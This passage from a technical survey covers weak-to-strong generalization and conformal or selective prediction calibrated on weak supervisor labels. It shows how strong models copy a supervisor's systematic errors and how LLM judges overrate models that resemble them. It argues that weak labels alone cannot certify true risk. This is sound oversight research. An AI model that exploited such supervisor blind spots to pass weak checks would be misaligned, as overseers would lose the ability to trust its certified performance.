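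More weak labels don't necessarily help. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels does not converge to the true function as the dataset grows, because the labels are biased. Students do better where they have knowledge of their own. In the simple model that Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student learns easy features from the teacher and harder ones, which the teacher can't represent, from its own pretraining.

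### When a student corrects its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a student corrects its teacher's errors. They assume the teacher always gives the same label to the same input, so its errors have no random component. The user chooses what counts as a neighbour of an input, such as a paraphrase of a text.

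Among inputs with the same true label, the teacher labels most correctly and mislabels a share ε. The expansion condition, with constants c and q, applies to sets of correctly labelled inputs that the student might get right. If such a set makes up a share u > q of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up a share greater than cu of the mislabelled ones.

Suppose the student gives neighbouring inputs the same answer. If it is right on 95 percent of the correctly labelled inputs and c is 0.8, more than 76 percent of the mislabelled inputs are neighbours of those it gets right, so it must be right on them too. The student can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled inputs wrong, which ordinary training penalises.

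Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the true error rate R within the class. Let R̃ be the rate of disagreement with the teacher and ρ the share of inputs on which the student's answer changes between neighbours. If the student fits the weak labels well enough and is stable on enough inputs, then

$$R \le \tilde R + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\rho.$$

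When c is near zero, the bound is no better than the worst case, R̃ + ε. When c is above 2/3 and the student is stable everywhere, the true error rate must be lower than the disagreement rate, so a certificate for the whole class would be too strict.

The condition fails when the mislabelled inputs are clustered away from correctly labelled ones, because the student then has no correct labels nearby to offset the wrong ones. The choice of student also matters. Lang and colleagues consider a teacher that labels film reviews by checking for the words "incredible" and "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two and reproduce the teacher exactly.

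They tested a better student, a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT. SentenceBERT is a pretrained model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The teacher labelled reviews by which of the two words occurred more often. The figures below cover only the reviews the teacher labelled, and the student's error rates are the highest from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
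|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Student's true error rate | 4% | 35% |

For the same student and teacher, disagreement overstates the student's error rate by 8 points on negative reviews and understates it by 6 points on positive ones. With two labels, these rates imply that the student repeated about one in seven of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews and about three in five on positive ones. These fractions are rough because the worst values may come from different runs.

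A user who has only weak labels can't check the condition, because measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong. Even with true labels, Lang and colleagues could only approximate c, because finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable. They retrained the classifier many times and took the lowest value they found.

### How many mistakes a later set of students copied

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the original study's tasks, and trained the students with the confidence loss. They trained each strong model on true labels to give a ceiling for the student's performance. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the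 student was right 71.9 percent of the time. Each task had only two labels, so the student repeated the supervisor's mistake in the other 28.1 percent of these cases.

This leaves out the inputs that the ceiling model also got wrong, so it doesn't show that corrections easily outnumber shared errors. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2 percent of inputs, the ceiling models on 86.3 percent, and at least one of the two on 89.2 percent. So the supervisor alone was wrong on 10 percent of inputs, and both were wrong on another 10.8 percent.

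On the first group, the student made unrewarded corrections on about 7 percent of all inputs and shared errors on about 3 percent. If it got everything in the second group wrong, shared errors would rise to about 14 percent of all inputs, and it would disagree with the supervisor on only about 11 percent, though its true error rate was 17.5 percent. Corrections and shared errors would balance if the student were right on about 30 percent of the second group. That seems unlikely, since the same strong model got those inputs wrong even after training on true labels. These estimates combine averages over 180 training runs, so they show the likely direction of the gap between disagreement and true error better than its size.

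Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where they had differed more from the supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Choosing a supervisor with different weaknesses may therefore help, although this evidence is correlational.

### Models that did not learn from each other

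A company may also check its model with a supervisor that had no part in training it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using many separately built models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
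|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models one standard deviation above the average accuracy agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8.

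These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't give the overall rate of shared errors. In a second test, Kim and colleagues used one model, the judge, to grade the others by treating its answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted their wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong where it had erred. A weak supervisor is by definition less accurate than the model it grades, so its certificate would tend to be too strict if the model hadn't learned from its labels.

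If the model is wrong less than half as often as the supervisor, it must be right on more than half of the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, even if all of its errors fall on those inputs. These unrewarded corrections therefore outnumber the shared errors. But the user would need to know the model's true error rate to use this argument.

Kim and colleagues compared models on all questions, but a certificate covers only the questions the model answers. A model's most confident errors may be common misconceptions that also appear in the supervisor's labels. If so, the gap could be reversed on answered questions.

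Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more similar as models improve, using 130 models and a different measure. It takes the probability that two models choose the same answer, c_obs, and compares it with c_exp, the value for two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

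In a separate test, nine judge models marked written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

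### Separating the causes

A model may share an error with its supervisor because it learned from the supervisor's labels, because the two models had similar training data, or because the question misleads almost everyone. All three causes make a certificate too lenient, but they call for different remedies. A supervisor from a different company might not share errors that come from similar training data, but it would probably still get a misleading question wrong.

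Much of the agreement between separately built models seems to come from misleading questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A panel of weak supervisors therefore does not reliably remove shared errors.

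When the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, as if the question had misled them all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates, where models' errors on the same item were correlated. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible key errors. Removing those items changed the average error per item across models by only 5.3 percent, so mistakes in the key were not the main source of the correlated errors.

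Researchers have to subtract the effect of the question to find what is specific to a pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each model answers every question five times. For each pair, the study uses all the other models to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong option, then measures how much more the pair agrees than those estimates predict. The measures used by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues take errors spread evenly across the wrong options as their baseline, so they count agreement caused by a popular wrong option as similarity between models.

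Some similarity remains after this kind of correction. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each language model's skill, then correlated the residuals for each pair of language models. The two highest correlations among the 276 pairs were between two Phi models and between two Llama models. Related models share architecture and training methods as well as data, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of data. Separating the effect of shared training data from that of misleading questions is even harder when the models come from different companies, because they probably all learned from much of the same web text.

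The effect of learning from weak labels is easier to isolate, because researchers can train the same strong model on true labels for comparison. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the 28.1 percent of mistakes that students repeated where the ceiling model was right is an estimate of this effect. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since a second model trained on true labels would also miss some inputs that the first got right. Other causes must explain much of the larger group, where the ceiling model was also wrong. If the supervisor's and ceiling model's errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3 percent of inputs, but both were wrong on 10.8 percent. Some of the difference arises because the average mixes easy and hard tasks.

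### Whether the student inherits the supervisor's confidence

Selective prediction also depends on the student's confidence, which may come partly from the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied calibration in this setting. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence. They prove that the calibration errors of student and supervisor obey

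$$\big|\mathrm{MCE}(\text{student}) - \mathrm{MCE}(\text{supervisor})\big| \le 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}},$$

where MCE adds up, over all labels, the average difference between the predicted probability and the true frequency. The distance d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has d = 0 and inherits its calibration error exactly.

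The bound is loose once the models differ noticeably. For two labels, MCE is twice the usual expected calibration error, so the two models' expected calibration errors can differ by up to 10 percentage points at d = 0.01 and by up to 31 at d = 0.1. Yao and colleagues tested small GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the less harmful of two replies. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor's size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, which they attribute to a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and how closely the student follows the supervisor.

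Selective prediction uses only the order of the confidences, so calibration error matters less than whether high confidence predicts a right answer or agreement with the supervisor. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives direct evidence from ordinary distillation, where a student learns from the outputs of a teacher model that need not be weaker. Students trained only on the teacher's top label had confidences that matched how often they agreed with that label, but not how often they were right. If the same happens with a weak supervisor, the threshold search will admit copied mistakes early.

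Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities were not calibrated to its top label. When a supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, that probability conveys some of the supervisor's uncertainty to the student, which the answer alone would not. Burns and colleagues used such probabilities on their language tasks and found that their supervisors were typically well calibrated, so their students' confidences may have been more accurate than if they had been trained on plain labels.

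Training methods can also reduce some of the teacher's overconfidence. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained image classifiers with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. A student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher. A student of a weaker teacher kept that teacher's fairly stable calibration but did not become much more accurate. Both students were calibrated against true labels, so neither result shows how to use weak labels alone to tell whether a student's confidence tracks the truth or the supervisor.

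## Coverage of conformal prediction sets calibrated on wrong labels

In conformal prediction, wrong calibration labels affect the prediction sets only by moving the threshold. Whether the sets still contain the true label at the target rate depends on how the weak labels' scores compare with the true labels' scores.

### How wrong labels move the threshold

Let F(t) be the probability that the true label's score s(X, Y) is at most t, and let F̃(t) be the same probability for the weak label's score s(X, Ỹ). The user sorts the weak-label scores of the calibration examples and obtains a threshold q̃. A new prediction set C(X) contains the true label exactly when s(X, Y) ≤ q̃, so the true coverage is

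$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\tilde q)\big],$$

where the expectation averages over calibration sets. The conformal guarantee concerns a different quantity, E[F̃(q̃)], which is at least 1 − α.

If weak labels tend to have larger scores than true labels, the threshold is too high and the sets are larger than necessary. Let F and F̃ be the cumulative distribution functions of the true-label and weak-label scores. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) proves that true coverage is at least 1 − α whenever F(t) ≥ F̃(t) for every t. If F also never exceeds F̃ by more than u, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1) + u. If weak labels tend to have smaller scores, the threshold is too low and coverage can fall short of 1 − α.

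In the earlier four-option question, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.85 gave a set of two options. The set would contain all four options if wrong calibration labels raised the threshold to 0.95, and only the first if they lowered it to 0.60. The user can't tell which has happened, because they see only the weak-label scores.

The difference between true coverage and weak-label coverage has the same structure as the gap between selective risk and proxy risk:

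$$P(Y \in C) - P(\tilde Y \in C) = P(Y \in C,\ \tilde Y \notin C) - P(\tilde Y \in C,\ Y \notin C).$$

Both events on the right-hand side require the weak label to be wrong, so the two coverages differ by at most the supervisor's error rate. When every set contains only the model's top answer, the first event is an unrewarded correction and the second is a shared error.

### Labels that are wrong at random

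Most of the reassuring theory concerns random flips. With probability ε, a label drawn uniformly from all K possible labels replaces the true one. The draw may return the true label, so the share of wrong labels is slightly below ε. For an input x whose prediction set holds m labels,

$$P(\tilde Y \in C \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(Y \in C \mid x) + \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{K}.$$

The set is therefore more likely to contain the true label than the weak label whenever it does better than m labels picked at random.

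Einbinder and colleagues ensure this by requiring the classifier to rank each input's labels in the order of their actual probabilities. A set of m labels then holds the m most probable ones, and their total probability is at least m/K. An earlier version of the work, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), proved this for adaptive prediction sets. For the one-minus-probability score, it required the classifier to output the exact probabilities of the weak labels and limited the flip rate. The journal version requires only the correct ranking for either score. It also covers any noise that moves each label's probability towards 1/K without changing the order. Under random flips, coverage exceeds the target by at most ε(K−1)/K + 1/(n+1).

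No real classifier ranks every label correctly on every input, but coverage is an average and needs less than that. Averaging the equation above over inputs and rearranging it gives

$$P(Y \in C) - P(\tilde Y \in C) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(P(\tilde Y \in C) - \frac{\mathbb{E}|C|}{K}\right),$$

where E|C| is the average number of labels in a set. The quality of the classifier matters here only through the size of its sets.

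Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, obtained a gap of this form for data that arrive one example at a time. The online method they studied starts with some threshold and adjusts it after each label appears. If the set missed the label, the threshold rises by η(1 − α), and if the set contained it, the threshold falls by ηα, where η is a step size. These steps balance only when the sets miss a share α of the labels they are compared with. Under random flips those labels are partly wrong, and the long-run gap between true coverage and the target is

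$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left((1-\alpha) - \frac{\text{average set size}}{K}\right).$$

Other terms in Xi and colleagues' bound shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. They did not have to assume that weak-label scores tend to be larger, an assumption they consider too strong for general use.

Coverage falls below the target only if the sets contain more than K(1 − α) labels on average. With ten labels and a 90 percent target, that is more than nine labels per set. Picking nine of ten labels at random already gives 90 percent coverage, so the model would have to do worse than random guessing. Xi and colleagues note that this generally happens only when the model performs very badly, which is uncommon in practice.

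Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) report results in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that can be used to check the formula. They created two synthetic five-class datasets, randomly flipped the training and calibration labels with ε = 0.2, and calibrated four kinds of classifier on each dataset. With a target of 90 percent, true coverage ranged from 95.1 to 98.9 percent. Given the average set sizes they report, the formula predicts all eight coverage values to within one percentage point.

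The extra coverage comes from larger sets, which held between 2.7 and 3.5 of the five labels on average. A version of the method that corrected for the known noise needed between 1.5 and 3.1. The difference can be much larger when there are more labels. Suppose there are 100 labels, ε is 0.2 and the model is perfect. Its top answer matches the weak label about 80 percent of the time, and each further label adds only 0.2 percentage points of coverage. To cover 90 percent of the weak labels, its sets must contain half of all the labels on average, although the top answer alone would always cover the true label.

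### Contamination and its asymmetry

Clarkson and colleagues also studied a more general kind of error. In their model, a share 1 − ε of the calibration examples comes from the same distribution as future inputs with correct labels, and the rest comes from some other distribution. Let F₁ and F₂ be the score distributions of the clean and contaminated examples. The coverage of clean future examples then lies between

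$$1-\alpha + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_1(\tilde q) - F_2(\tilde q)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1} + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_1(\tilde q) - F_2(\tilde q)\big].$$

If contaminated scores tend to be larger, so that F₂(t) ≤ F₁(t) for every t, coverage is at least 1 − α. The reverse ordering guarantees under-coverage only if F₂ exceeds F₁ by at least 1/(ε(n+1)) everywhere. Clarkson and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign that conformal prediction has some robustness to large outliers.

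The asymmetry gives little protection in practice. The margin exists because a finite calibration set can add up to 1/(n+1) to coverage, so it shrinks as the set grows. With ε = 0.05, the margin is 0.02 for 1,000 examples and 0.002 for 10,000. Coverage can also fall without F₂ exceeding F₁ everywhere, since only its values near the threshold matter. In a regression test where Clarkson and colleagues contaminated 20 percent of the examples, the condition for guaranteed under-coverage could never hold. Coverage still fell from above the target to below it at about the point where the contaminating errors became smaller than the ordinary ones.

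This kind of contamination can't reduce coverage very much. The sets miss at most a share α of examples drawn like the calibration data, and a share 1 − ε of those examples are clean. Even if every miss falls on a clean example, the sets miss at most α/(1 − ε) of the clean examples. With a 90 percent target and 5 percent contamination, coverage on clean examples is therefore at least about 89.5 percent.

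But this argument requires the correctly labelled examples to resemble future inputs. If the supervisor errs mostly on hard inputs, its correctly labelled examples are disproportionately easy, and the limit of α/(1 − ε) no longer applies. Clarkson and colleagues prove that coverage under label noise is at least 1 − α if, for each class, the true label's score tends to be lower than any other label's. Most reasonable classifiers should satisfy this condition, but the proof also makes a similar assumption to the one above, that within a class the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel easy and hard inputs.

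### Tests with human labels

Einbinder and colleagues tested the theory on real labelling mistakes using CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small images. They treated the majority vote as the true label and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, which differed from the majority on about 5 percent of the images. The classifier had been trained on separate, clean labels. They used 2,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing, set a 90 percent coverage target, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Coverage was 90 percent when they calibrated on the majority labels and about 93 percent when they used the single annotator's labels.

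The classifier agreed with the majority on 93 percent of the images and with the single annotator on 90 percent. The images where it corrected the annotator, and was marked wrong for it, therefore outnumbered those where it repeated the annotator's mistake by about 3 percent of all images. Since the annotator was wrong on only about 5 percent, the classifier repeated at most about a fifth of the annotator's mistakes. The annotator was slightly more accurate than the classifier, so this was not a case of weak supervision.

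The choice of true label matters even more. If the most common answer to each image defines its true label, an image that misleads most people counts as correctly labelled, so the experiment can't contain mistakes that most supervisors would make. Einbinder and colleagues also predicted the average rating that about 200 people gave a photograph, after calibrating on the average of ten randomly chosen raters. The intervals were again too wide and covered the true average too often. Here too, the label errors came only from sampling a few people from the group that defined the truth.

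A test on CIFAR-100N is more demanding because the classifier was also trained on the human errors. These labels are wrong for 40 percent of the images when sorted into 100 fine categories and for 25 percent when sorted into 20 broad ones. Einbinder and colleagues merged the images in groups of four, trained a classifier on 40,000 images with noisy labels, and calibrated it on 2,000 more. They used conformal risk control to limit the average share of true labels missing from a set. On clean test labels, this share stayed within the target at every level they tried.

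So a model can learn from very inaccurate labels and still produce valid sets. Crowd workers' errors vary from person to person, though, and students in the earlier imitation experiments tended to filter out such errors. A single supervisor that repeats the same mistake gives the student a more consistent error to learn.

### Errors that reduce coverage

Einbinder and colleagues compared several kinds of label error on synthetic data with ten classes, changing 5 percent of the training and calibration labels each time. With a 90 percent coverage target, changing labels at random raised coverage to about 94 percent for a classifier that used the exact probabilities of the weak labels. Changing labels between classes in proportion to how often the classifier confuses those classes had a similar effect.

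Relabelling the rarest class as the most common one lowered coverage. Such errors are reportedly not unusual in medicine, where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormality for a normal case. A classifier trained on these labels assigns a high probability to "normal" on the abnormal cases. The wrong labels then have low scores, which lower the threshold, while the true labels have high scores and are left out of the prediction sets.

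In an appendix, they built a harsher version called "wrong to right", in which they took calibration examples the model had misclassified and replaced the true label with the model's answer. Changing 5 percent of the labels this way reduced coverage to about 85 percent with the one-minus-probability score and about 87 percent with adaptive prediction sets. They also searched for the most damaging way to change the same number of labels, and this too reduced coverage to about 85 percent. That is the theoretical limit, because true coverage can fall below weak-label coverage by at most the error rate.

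The choice of score matters because one-minus-probability always gives the model's top answer the lowest score of any label. A wrong label that matches the top answer therefore lowers that example's score as far as possible. With adaptive prediction sets, the top answer's score grows with the model's confidence in it, so a wrong label that matches a confident top answer has less effect on the threshold.

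Einbinder and colleagues regard such noise as pathological and unlikely without a malicious attacker, which is hard to accept for weak supervision. "Wrong to right" adds shared errors to the calibration set, and a student trained on a supervisor's labels produces them without anyone intending it, as in the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues. Unlike a real supervisor's labels, the attack in the appendix contains no unrewarded corrections to offset the shared errors, but it moves the threshold in the same direction.

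Numerical labels can have the same problem. In a synthetic regression test, Einbinder and colleagues moved each calibration value towards the overall mean by a random fraction of up to one half. The resulting intervals were too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. A grader who avoids very high and very low marks would make this kind of error.

They also prove that for any noise that changes the overall label frequencies, there is some score function for which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean ones. The proof gives a score of 0 to the labels that the noise makes more common and a score of 1 to all others. Noisy calibration labels then have a score of 0 more often than clean ones, so the threshold is more often 0 and the sets more often exclude every label with a score of 1.

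This score ignores the input, and nobody would choose it. The result also shows only that coverage is lower than with clean labels, and coverage falls below 1 − α only if the noise is large enough. The proposition therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every score function, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary scores fail.

The 2022 version concluded that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. The journal version limits the claim to noise that is "dispersive and increases variability", which means it spreads an input's labels more evenly over the possible answers. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) starts from the premise that corrupted labels invalidate the usual guarantee and develops ways to restore it.

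A weak model used as a supervisor often fails the condition about variability. When each input has one true label, the theorem for classification requires that label to be the most probable weak label on every input. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 40 percent of hard inputs. The first draws its answer afresh each time and is right with probability 0.6 on each hard input, so it meets the requirement. The second always gives the same answer to the same input, so the most probable weak label is wrong on 40 percent of the hard inputs and the theorem does not cover it.

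### The imitator's prediction sets

The two-region example from the section on selective risk shows how far coverage can fall when errors are systematic. Hard inputs make up 20 percent of the total. The imitator repeats most of the supervisor's mistakes on them, and the corrector avoids nearly all of those mistakes. The table shows how often a set containing only the model's top answer includes each label.

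| | Easy, either model | Hard, imitator | Hard, corrector | All, imitator | All, corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the weak label | 99% | 94% | 59% | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| Set contains the true label | 99% | 62% | 95% | 91.6% | 98.2% |

Suppose the user sets a 98 percent target, uses the one-minus-probability score and has plenty of calibration data. The imitator's top answer matches the weak label 98 percent of the time, so the threshold settles where each set holds one label. True coverage is 91.6 percent, 6.4 points below the target. An online method wouldn't detect the problem either, because it raises the threshold only when a set misses the weak label, and it counts a set as correct when the imitator repeats the weak supervisor's error.

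The corrector's top answer matches the true label on 98.2 percent of inputs, but the weak label on only 91 percent. To reach the target coverage of weak labels, it has to return both possible labels on some inputs. If it is less confident on hard inputs than on easy ones, and its confidence doesn't predict which hard inputs it and the weak supervisor disagree on, it must return both labels on about 85 percent of the hard inputs. This raises coverage of the true labels to about 99 percent, but a set containing both labels is uninformative. The better model therefore seems more uncertain, while the worse one returns smaller sets that cover the true labels less often than the target.

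With a 90 percent target, even checking average coverage against trusted labels might not reveal the imitator's problem. The threshold would leave some of the imitator's sets empty, so suppose the user always keeps the top answer. The sets then contain the true label on 91.6 percent of all inputs, which meets the target, but they miss it on 38 percent of hard inputs.

These misses are hard to see in the average because most inputs are easy. The 38 percent miss rate applies to only a fifth of the inputs, so it adds 7.6 points to the overall miss rate. The easy inputs add another 0.8 points, which brings the overall rate to 8.4 percent.

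### Calibrating the hard region separately

The usual remedy for uneven coverage is to calibrate separately in each group. Suppose the user somehow knows which inputs are hard and sets a separate threshold for them, still using weak labels. With a 90 percent target, the imitator's true coverage on hard inputs stays at 62 percent. Its top answer matches the weak label on 94 percent of those inputs, so sets of one label are enough to meet the target on the weak labels.

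A stricter target helps only to the extent that the imitator's confidence reflects the truth. To raise weak-label coverage in the hard region from 94 to 98 percent, the imitator has to add the second label in two-thirds of the cases where it disagrees with the supervisor. If its confidence can't distinguish those cases from the others, it returns both labels on two-thirds of all hard inputs, and true coverage rises to about 87 percent. If its confidence identifies the disagreements perfectly, it returns both labels on only 4 percent of hard inputs. True coverage then rises to 64 percent at most, because the imitator shares nearly all its mistakes with the supervisor and the sets for those shared mistakes don't change. The second case is more worrying for a student whose confidence has come to predict its supervisor's answers.

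Separate calibration makes the corrector's sets less useful. Its top answer matches the weak label on only 59 percent of hard inputs, so to meet a 90 percent target there it must return both labels on about three-quarters of them, even though its single answers would have been right 95 percent of the time.

Dividing the inputs more finely doesn't solve the problem. Sets that held only the supervisor's answer would contain the weak label for every individual input, but they would contain the true label on only 60 percent of hard inputs.

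## What weak labels cannot reveal without further assumptions

Stricter targets, more calibration data and separate thresholds for hard inputs all failed to fix the imitator's guarantees. A more sophisticated procedure would fail too, because the weak labels alone don't show whether the supervisor is right or systematically wrong.

### Two worlds with the same data

The user's data in the two-region example could have come from either of two worlds. In the noisy world, the supervisor makes the mistakes described earlier, and in the clean world, every weak label is true. The inputs, the weak labels, and the models' answers and confidences have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Only the true labels differ, and the user never observes them.

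| | Proxy risk, both worlds | True risk, clean world | True risk, noisy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| Corrector | 9.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Suppose a procedure sometimes certifies that the imitator's risk is at most 5 percent. Its decision depends only on data with the same distribution in both worlds, so it issues the certificate equally often in both. The certificate is false in the noisy world, so a procedure with δ = 0.05 can issue it in at most 5 percent of calibration draws. The same limit applies in the clean world, even though the imitator easily meets the target there. A guarantee valid in both worlds has to allow for the higher of the two risks.

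The observed disagreement rates between the corrector and the supervisor, 41 percent on hard inputs and 1 percent on easy ones, would be the same in the clean world, where the corrector is wrong on 41 percent of the hard inputs. These rates alone therefore don't show that the supervisor makes more errors on hard inputs. The user may have good reasons to find the clean world unlikely, such as the corrector's record on similar tasks, but those reasons come from outside the calibration data. Collecting more weak labels only gives a more precise estimate of the same distribution. Labels from a second supervisor don't resolve the ambiguity either, because the truth could still differ from both labels wherever the two supervisors agree.

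If the user knows nothing about the supervisor's errors, every answer the model gives could be wrong, so no useful certificate is possible. For prediction sets with two possible labels, the true label could always be "yes" or always be "no", whatever the weak labels are. A procedure with 90 percent coverage in both cases must include each label at least 90 percent of the time, so its sets contain at least 1.8 labels on average. Including each label at random with probability 0.9 achieves the same coverage with sets of that average size.

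*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model that moves to a new environment. The user has true labels from the old environment and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one, and wants to reach the target coverage within every class. The proof takes one class and two groups of inputs, A and B, where the class has worse scores on A than on B. It compares two possible worlds that differ in whether the class occurs in A. If it does, the class needs a higher threshold. A rule that covers the class in both worlds has to include it often on A, which only makes the prediction sets larger in the world where the class never occurs there. More unlabelled inputs don't reduce this added size, and neither would weak labels with the same distribution in both worlds.

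Han and colleagues stress that their result applies only when nothing links the two environments. An assumption such as label shift, where class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, rules out some possible worlds and can make a guarantee possible again.

### Labels that only narrow down the answer

Some weak labels are incomplete but not wrong. For example, a customer who buys one kind of milk reveals a favourite, but not how they rank the others. In *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a form of conformal prediction for such data and found that it needed a new definition of coverage. In their framework, each calibration example comes with a set W of labels compatible with the supervision, and W always contains the true label.

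They first show why ordinary coverage is too ambitious. Let p(x, y) be the probability, over draws of the calibration set, that a procedure's prediction set for input x contains label y. If the procedure covers the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution that satisfies their assumption, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{y \in W} p(X, y)\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The two-worlds argument explains this. If the true label were always the member of W that the procedure is least likely to include, the inputs and compatible sets would still have the same distribution. The procedure would therefore behave the same, and its coverage would equal the left-hand side.

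If W always contains at least L labels, the prediction sets must contain at least L(1 − α) labels on average. When a supervisor narrows ten options to four, 90 percent coverage requires an average of at least 3.6 labels per set, even for a model whose top answer is always right. Prediction sets usually contain every label whose score is below a threshold. Cauchois and colleagues show that, with large samples, such a set must contain nearly all of W with probability at least 1 − α.

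Their weaker goal, called weak coverage, is that the prediction set and W have at least one label in common:

$$P\big(C(X) \cap W \neq \emptyset\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

To guarantee with a chosen probability that the prediction set shares at least one label with the weak label set W, the user gives each calibration example the smallest nonconformity score among the labels in its W, then sets the threshold as in split conformal prediction. The prediction set shares a label with W exactly when this smallest score is at or below the threshold, so the usual ranking argument applies. This guarantee suits a shop that wants to stock at least one acceptable product for each customer.

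Counting a prediction set as a success whenever it overlaps the weak label W is less useful when only one answer is right. In the four-option question with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, W is {2, 3} if the supervisor can say only that the answer is option 2 or option 3. With a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set contains options 1 and 2. It shares option 2 with W, so it counts as a success even if the answer is option 3.

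Both the theorem and the weaker goal assume that W contains the true label. If the supervisor always gives one label, W has one member, and the assumption holds only if the supervisor is never wrong. In the two-region example, the imitator's one-label sets intersect W 98 percent of the time but contain the true label only 91.6 percent of the time. Widening W to both labels wherever the supervisor might be wrong would restore the assumption, but any non-empty set would then count as a success on those inputs.

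A less drastic repair is to allow W to miss the true label with some small probability η. If the user scores each calibration example by the largest score in W instead of the smallest, the prediction set contains all of W with probability at least 1 − α, and therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α − η. This guarantee requires an upper limit on how often the supervisor is wrong, which the user can't get from the weak labels.

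### Adding a cap to the proxy risk

Recall that selective risk exceeds proxy risk by at most the supervisor's error rate on the answered inputs. If the user knows that this rate is at most ε̄, then

$$R \le \tilde R + \bar\varepsilon.$$

The user runs Selection with Guaranteed Risk on the weak labels and adds ε̄ to the resulting bound. Meeting a target r\* requires a bound on proxy risk of at most r\* − ε̄.

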